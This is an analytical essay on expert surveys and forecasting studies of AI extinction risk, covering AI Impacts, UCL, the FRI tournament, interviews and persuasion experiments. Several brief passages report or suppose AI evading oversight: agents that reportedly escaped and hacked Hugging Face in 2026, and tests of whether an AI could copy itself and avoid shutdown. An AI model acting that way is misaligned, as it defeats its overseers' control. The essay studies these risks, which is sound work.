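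The dates for all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The dates should be close together, because a machine that can do everything a surgeon does can do the surgeon's job. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

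Forecasts for the same milestone can also change with how the question is asked. For the question about tasks, AI Impacts gave some researchers a probability and asked for the number of years, and gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied an even chance within 34.

These gaps also affect estimates of extinction risk, because most of the arguments concern AI that exceeds humans at nearly everything. Over the next hundred years, a respondent who expects such AI in 2047 has decades of danger to consider, while one who expects it in 2116 has hardly any. If a few changes to the question can move the same group from one date to the other, the group's estimate of the probability of extinction by any given year can't be precise either.

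### What researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer

The UCL team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading the replies and sorting them by hand into topics. Of the 3,718 replies, 3.4 percent (about 126) mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Hype, at 5.1 percent, also came up more often than existential risk. One respondent, whose reply Karanam filed under malicious use, said they were worried not about a rogue superintelligence but about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

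Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the replies allow. A researcher could think AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity within a century and also be certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. If AI Impacts asked her for a probability of extinction, she would answer 5 percent. If UCL asked what worries her most, she might well answer "misinformation". With the same views, she would match the 5 percent median in the AI Impacts survey but would not be counted in UCL's 3.4 percent.

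The AI Impacts data suggest that many real researchers resemble her. In 2023, some respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme". The two surveys therefore agree quite well about researchers' priorities, and the apparent contradiction comes from comparing how likely researchers think an outcome is with how much priority they give it.

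The 3.4 percent for existential risk also looks less small next to the other figures, since even the most common worry came from only about a tenth of respondents. Several of Karanam's other topics also concern advanced AI: alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI in general (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, they add up to at most 12 percent, and somewhat less if some replies fell under more than one topic. So perhaps one researcher in ten named something in this area as a main worry, about as many as named malicious use.

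An open question has the advantage of measuring what is already on people's minds, while a direct question about extinction gets a number even from people who have never considered it. An answer of 5 percent doesn't show that researchers with such unformed views on the future of AI fear extinction.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that about four in ten of the UCL respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent were in favor. Wanting slower development evidently does not imply that extinction is a respondent's main worry.

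### The disputes with Etzioni, Mitchell and Scientific American

Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, carried out his survey because he distrusted Müller and Bostrom's, which Bostrom had relied on in *Superintelligence*. He objected that many of their respondents came from specialized conferences and few from the top of the field. The breakdown by group supports his objection, since the conference attendees interested in AGI were three times as pessimistic as the most-cited authors. Etzioni instead surveyed the fellows of AAAI, whom the society elects for their achievements. None of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, and 92.5 percent said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review under a headline stating that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

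Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, among the best-known people warning about the risk, was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". They added that Bostrom thought the experts' dates were, if anything, too early. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the danger, and more than half of their respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity.

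Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, because experts can consider AI a threat even if they expect the danger to be decades away. But the figure they cited comes from the sample that Etzioni had criticized, and it includes outcomes that are only "on balance bad". The first AI Impacts survey, held the same year, covered a broader group and included questions about both timing and danger. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5 percent probability, which is lower than Müller and Bostrom's average but hardly supports the claim that experts see no threat.

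In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two coauthors wrote in the New York Times that half of more than 700 researchers surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim the following month and found that only 162 people had answered that question. About 81 of them had given 10 percent or more, far fewer than the 350 that half of 700 would suggest.

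Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that AI Impacts showed the question to only a random subset of respondents, to keep the survey short, so the others had not skipped it. A random sample of 162 out of 738 people is enough to estimate the share in the whole group to within about eight percentage points. In 2023 nearly everyone who took part answered one of the three versions of the question (1,321, 661 and 655 people).

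Mitchell was right to correct the number, and Harari and his coauthors had also picked the version of the question with the highest median. Still, "about half" was a fair description of the people who replied in 2022. Another question that year, with five outcomes, got 559 answers, and 48 percent of those respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. By 2023 the share had dropped to 38 percent.

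In 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several criticisms of the 2023 survey. Critics argued that merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. They also pointed to links between AI Impacts and effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions because of how they were framed. The mathematician Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it.

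Grace answers that half of respondents were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. On funding, she writes that AI Impacts used much of the money to pay respondents about $50 each, so that people without strong views would reply too. Spending $100,000 to reduce a bias would make little sense if AI Impacts meant to introduce the same bias to please the donor. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't fully answer the charge about framing. The mean answer was 9 percent on one question and 16 percent on another, which shows that the form of a question can matter even when nobody intends it.

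### The researchers who did not reply

Dietterich's refusal raises the broader problem of nonresponse. About 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't answer. If those who think extinction is far-fetched were less likely to answer, the published figures are too high.

AI Impacts took several precautions, such as describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would mention extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished, so very few can have left in protest at its contents. About 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

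The team also compared the people who replied with those who did not. Women replied at about two-thirds the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a survey with more of them would have reported a greater risk.

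Grace relies most on another check. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were campaigning about AI risk, so an excess of campaigners can't explain the median.

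Still, a fairly small nonresponse bias could have raised the median to 5 percent. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Suppose that 48 percent of those who didn't reply, who made up 85 percent of the people contacted, would have done the same. The share among everyone contacted would then be 0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 48, or 49.5 percent, and the median would fall below 5 percent. Grace's checks can't rule out such a ten-point difference between those who replied and those who didn't.

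Deliberate refusals like Dietterich's probably could not change the median on their own. Grace estimated from a small informal poll that people with such motives might make up around 10 percent of non-respondents, or 8.5 percent of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered below 5 percent, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who replied, the share at 5 percent or above would fall from 58 to about 53 percent, and the median would not change.

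If the true median were lower, it would probably be 2 or 3 percent, not zero. It would be negligible only if the researchers who didn't respond held very different opinions from those who did, and nobody has produced evidence of that. The survey is good enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, and Grace uses it to do so. She also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway, so they may as well know what informed people guess. She does not regard the forecasts as reliable.

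The same caution applies even more to the UCL survey. Grace points out that only 4 percent of those invited took part, that UCL apparently discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and that she could find no report of UCL trying to measure who hadn't responded. She runs the competing survey and so has a reason to look for faults, but 4 percent is low by any standard. An earlier review she cites found a median response rate of 26 percent across 199 surveys, though about 10 percent is normal for mailing lists as long as hers. If worried and unworried people reply at different rates, UCL's larger number of respondents makes its estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

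### Probabilities without reasons

Van Erven complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Two respondents might both answer 10 percent, one thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus and the other of a machine that resists being switched off. If a critic showed that the second danger was imaginary, only the second respondent would have a reason to lower their estimate, and nobody could tell from the survey how far the median should fall.

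AI Impacts also asked respondents about particular arguments. It gave them a summary of Russell's warning that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a point Wiener had made earlier. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Respondents also judged a version of Good's intelligence explosion argument, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

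Respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only one trait, that the systems would "take actions to attain power", had a median below 50 percent. Power-seeking is a disputed step in many arguments for extinction. Many of the people who see some risk of extinction therefore doubt that power-seeking machines will exist by 2043. They had no opportunity to explain their answers, but they may expect such machines later, have misuse in mind, or think that even an unlikely trait leaves a 5 percent risk.

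It is also unclear how much knowledge the estimates reflect. Grace uses the 5 percent median among people who had hardly thought about the subject to show that campaigners did not distort the result. But if people who had thought about it for years gave the same median, 5 percent may simply be the answer people give when something seems unlikely but not absurd. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey by Severin Field, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, so familiarity may matter more than the AI Impacts median suggests.

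People who have not worked out their own view may repeat a figure they have read, and language models can do the same. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the general extinction question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so he doubts that their answers are independent judgments.

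Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys agree most clearly that society should give more priority to AI safety research. In 2023, 70 percent said so, up from 49 percent in 2016. People can agree on this while disagreeing about how large the risk is, where it comes from and whether it includes extinction.

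## Forecasting studies and interviews that ask experts for their reasons

Survey respondents can write "5 percent" without explaining the number or hearing from anyone who disagrees. Since 2022, several groups have gone beyond such surveys by paying forecasters to argue with each other, interviewing researchers at length, and recording people's estimates before and after they heard an argument that AI could cause extinction. Most people who already had a view kept it, but those new to the question sometimes changed their estimates a lot.

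### Forecasters paid to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people make predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the danger to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political events no more than a year or two ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, which was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and reach estimates both groups could accept.

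Nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction, so on long-term questions FRI rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. It also gave them a reason to explain their forecasts, because it wanted rationales that would make other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants worked in teams that competed for money.

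The AI experts and superforecasters did not converge. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The experts' figure is not far from the 5 percent median in the AI Impacts surveys, although those questions had no 2100 deadline and included outcomes other than extinction.

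Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

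Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected faster technical progress in every field, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. FRI found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the track records give no reason to prefer the experts' 3 percent estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

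The errors about AI still matter, since someone who gave a low figure because they thought powerful AI was far away now has a reason to raise it. Participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tournament's medians are a poor guide to what the same people would say in 2026.

In 2025 FRI began a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. FRI had to correct its report of one early question, which asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would describe AI progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which FRI first published as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress.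 But the experts could all have answered 23 percent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid".

### Two months of argument

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI. FRI tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. It also recruited eleven people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. These were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested many of them.

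Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each skeptic also had a video call with a concerned participant, in which each had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics read essays arguing for concern and questioned specialists from organizations including Google DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

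| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
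| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that leaves humanity with fewer than a million people, or a tiny economy, for at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring, so even the fall from 25 to 20 percent had little to do with the skeptics.

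Such stubbornness is common when scholars with opposing views work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about a third of participants in similar projects clearly said that someone had changed their beliefs, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, because each side could state the other's best arguments. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments that it would happen were theoretical. The concerned participants gave nearly the same points when they had to list the skeptics' best ones.

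The two groups also agreed that AI will surpass people at most mental work this century. They disagreed about what comes after that:

- how long it will take AI to far exceed humans in every relevant ability, including physical ones
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every last person would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

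These disagreements came from different ideas about what counts as good evidence. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use in forecasting. The skeptics were unlikely to be persuaded by more arguments of a kind they distrusted, which helps explain why 80 hours of discussion did so little to resolve the disagreements.

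The skeptics said that demonstrations would change their estimates. FRI asked participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

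Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If a skeptic sees a one-in-five chance of evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, their estimate today must be at least 0.2 × 1 percent, or 0.2 percent. It would therefore be inconsistent for a skeptic who starts at 0.1 percent to expect to move far, though some unlikely evidence could still change their mind completely.

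The OpenAI agents that escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gave a partial demonstration of what the skeptics had asked to see, closer than anything available in 2023. But the incident doesn't show that the agents could have kept themselves running against determined opposition.

FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common such disagreement is. The skeptics didn't think the danger was trivial, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes over a thousand years. Much of their dispute was about whether disaster would come this century.

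### What researchers say when they have time to explain

In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presented them with standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Gates noticed that machine learning researchers preferred to read material by people in their own field, which tends to be more technical and less philosophical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes how Severin Field later used a language model to extract the main objections and replies from 42 of the interviews. Some experts objected that AGI is too far away to worry about, that AI will remain a tool without goals of its own, or that people can always turn it off.

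Field and colleagues then conducted 25 interviews in August and September 2025 about a narrower subject, AI that automates AI research. The interviewees came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three American universities. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 ranked this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common worry, which 18 of them raised, was that it would speed up every other danger and leave less time to respond.

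All of them accepted that AI can help to improve AI, but they disagreed about step 4 of Good's argument, in which each improvement makes the next one possible until machines far surpass people. At some point in the interview, 16 of the 25 expressed doubt about this feedback loop. Some thought it would need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or the ability to recognize a promising hypothesis, and doubted that more training alone would provide one. Of the 21 who gave a clear view on that point, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could do the work of human AI researchers.

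Since 20 and 16 add up to 36, at least 11 of the 25 interviewees both ranked automation among the worst risks and doubted the feedback. They may think that even a modest speedup would be dangerous, or that an unlikely explosion deserves urgent attention. Either way, refuting Good's step 4 would not remove all of their concern.

Researchers at the companies took runaway improvement more seriously than academics did. The interviewees offered three explanations: people who already believe in it are more likely to join the companies, employees have seen their own models do better than expected, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate. Only the second gives an outsider a reason to side with the companies' researchers, and the interviews can't show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

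In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to look for the sources of disagreement in conversations from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and others. The models picked out 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each, then sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

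The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and compared them. On existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs, compared with 37 percent on jobs, where people who sounded opposed could often both be right. The disputes about existential risk were mainly over forecasts and claims about causes, and seldom over values.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure, although both regard human extinction as unacceptable and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and people to find countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century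 or more.

This method helps identify what two people would need to discuss, but it has limits. Across all subjects, the models had to supply at least one premise the speaker had left unsaid for about three-quarters of the conclusions. Two people checked the results for only a sample of thirty speakers. The podcast's guests are not a representative group, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The five categories also have no obvious place for the disagreement FRI found about whether to trust long theoretical arguments at all.

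### Whether knowing the arguments makes people worried

If skeptics haven't heard the arguments, explaining them should increase concern. Field's survey is the most direct attempt to find out what AI experts know. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, then how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

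Between 77 and 78 percent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to about 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention. The 78 percent is therefore not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe.

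Only 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who "had heard of" it, but the detailed results show that 37 percent knew at least a little about it, while the other 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

The least familiar respondents tended to be the least concerned, but the tendency was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated and −0.30 with the belief that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the first answer and 9 percent in the second. Its correlation with agreement that researchers should be concerned was only 0.09, which could easily be chance.

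Even a strong correlation would not show that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried about a danger may read more about it. The correlation could also come entirely from the mix of professions in Field's sample. Most of the safety researchers in it came from an AI safety fellowship, where people are likely both to know the terms and to be worried.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 academics know a term, and that 40 percent think the danger is exaggerated, whether they know the term or not. Now add 10 safety researchers who all know the term and take the danger seriously. Of the 30 people who know the term, 8 (27 percent) think the danger is exaggerated, compared with 32 (40 percent) of the 80 who don't know it. The survey would show a 13-point gap even though learning the term had changed no academic's mind. The gaps in Field's data are of similar size or somewhat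 larger. For example, 29 percent of those familiar with instrumental convergence thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term describes.

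Field included a small experiment to test whether reading warnings changes people's views. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including an excerpt from Joy's article in Wired and one by Russell, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention extinction. None of the texts had a significant effect on people's views. However, only 87 people answered afterward, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is very different from years of studying a subject.

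A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Soares, coauthor of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to 60–80 percent. The mean rose less, from about 51 to 57 percent, because 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

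Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most after the lecture. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Before the lecture, people who knew more about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who knew less. Afterward, those who knew more gave lower estimates than those who knew less. This pattern fits the idea that hearing the arguments has a strong effect the first time and little effect after that. It is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people become more concerned as they learn more.

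The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their initial answers were ten times as high as the median researcher's in the AI Impacts survey. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their answers to please the speaker. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

AI Impacts tried something similar on members of the American public who had not come to hear about AI. Grace and Young had summarized ten arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) and invited readers to vote on them. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, they showed each of 500 people one argument and asked for a probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment before and after. Sixty-five percent gave the same answer both times, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average rise was about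 1.3 percentage points.

Counterarguments seem to have mattered more than arguments. In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. The sample was small, but the result suggests that warnings are much less persuasive when readers see objections beside them.

Grace and Young also included a fake argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it did little to raise their estimates. Participants' ratings are therefore weak evidence about which arguments are good. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates. A reader suggested a plausible reason, which is that the experts mentioned in it gave about 5 percent, while the median participant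 had started at 11 percent, so deferring to the experts would have meant lowering that estimate.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. Narayanan had also helped write the criticism of the 2023 extinction statement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the two argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

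A forecaster can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. But no species has ever built a machine more intelligent than itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers do this for large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed, but nobody has a similar model of technology and government.

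That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. A good track record can be a reason to trust someone's judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success in predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction. They add that a track record can rarely show whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks.

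They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, their scores under a common scoring rule differ by roughly 0.01 points, so the more accurate forecaster leads by an average of about 0.0001 points per question. Luck makes individual scores vary by thousands of times that amount, so it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to tell which forecaster is better.

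The calculation is a good reason not to trust anyone's choice between 0.1 percent and one in a million. It is a weaker reason to distrust the 20 percent median of FRI's concerned participants, because a few hundred questions can show whether events to which someone gives a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. But a person who passes that test on elections and wars may not pass it on AI. FRI found that short-term accuracy did not correlate with views on long-term risk, which suggests that the test would not settle much.

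Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They are more favorable to forecasts of specific AI milestones, which people can check. But the tournament's participants did badly on several of those, predicting too little progress.

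Molly Hickman, who had worked on FRI's paired study, replied the following month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). Hickman argued that everyone makes forecasts, and that words such as "negligible" hide them. Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where Hickman then worked, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022. Al Jazeera had published an article on February 9 saying there would be no invasion, and Russia invaded on February 24.

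The Ukraine forecast is only a partial answer, because forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and learned within weeks whether they were right. Another of Hickman's examples unintentionally makes a better case for using numbers. In it, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge cyberattack, which they give a 1 percent chance. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already amounts to one in a hundred thousand, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if Hickman had written "negligible" and "worrying" instead of numbers.

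Hickman also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer to questions about bias is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a political claim rather than one about forecasting, and someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else would put the burden on the companies.

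In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes keeping numerical estimates but using more than one number. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides must have a star, and as many as four could. A single probability, such as one in three, does not show that range.

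Lohn would therefore ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they simply don't know. One expert might answer 25, 75 and 0 percent, and another 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 percent. In both answers, a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe, so both experts could report a p(doom) of 25 percent. But the first claims to understand the situation fully, while the second claims to know almost nothing. A government might act on the first expert's estimate but respond to the second by funding research. The experts would still have to supply all three numbers from their own judgment, so this approach would show how much they don't know but wouldn't reduce it.

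## The complaint that the warnings came without arguments

Anyone who gives a probability of extinction can expect to be asked how they arrived at it. In 2023 and 2024, the philosophers David Chalmers and Leonard Dung and the economist Tyler Cowen each looked for a proper argument behind the warnings and were dissatisfied. Their complaints sound alike, but a text that satisfied one of them might not satisfy the other two.

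### What Chalmers, Cowen and Dung wanted

Chalmers, who had rebuilt Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in 2010, asked in 2023 whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with premises and a conclusion. He would have accepted a text on any website, as long as people who expect ruin regarded it as the standard statement of their reasons.

Cowen's demand was much harder to meet. In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (April 2023), he described asking GPT-4 for the leading attempt to publish a canonical paper on AGI risk in a refereed science journal. The paper had to include a formal model "or calibration of some sort" and work toward showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 offered a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, neither of which fits. Cowen had also asked people who ought to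 know, and one answered "zero". He had looked at three papers, including Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and thought none came close to qualifying.

Cowen argued that if the risk is 99 percent, or even 30 percent, somebody should be able to model "the basic mechanics and interlocking pieces". He would have accepted a paper in a lesser journal, or a rejected one posted online with the referees' reports. He granted that the lack of such papers didn't make the claims wrong, but asked what a young person would infer from a similar lack in any other field.

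In a 2024 journal article, Dung complained about the literature as a whole. He wrote that few works explain explicitly why AI might threaten all of humanity, and that most of the discussion takes place in blog posts, internet forums and think-tank reports. He took this material seriously, and credited Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra with inspiring much of his thinking. But he thought the shortage of academic work had two harmful effects.

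One criticism is that the arguments are often too vague to evaluate. Suppose a blogger writes that advanced AI "will seek power". This could mean that every advanced AI will, which a single counterexample would refute, or that at least one will, which even a thousand harmless systems wouldn't refute. Until the blogger says which is meant, a critic can't tell what would count as an objection.

The lack of a standard, detailed statement of the case also makes it harder to criticize, because someone who refutes one version may be told that the real argument is in a different post. Academics also have little reason to try, because universities reward journal articles, not careful objections to forum posts. Dung concluded that most of the criticism was of low quality too. His article began to fill the gap by setting out his own argument with numbered premises.

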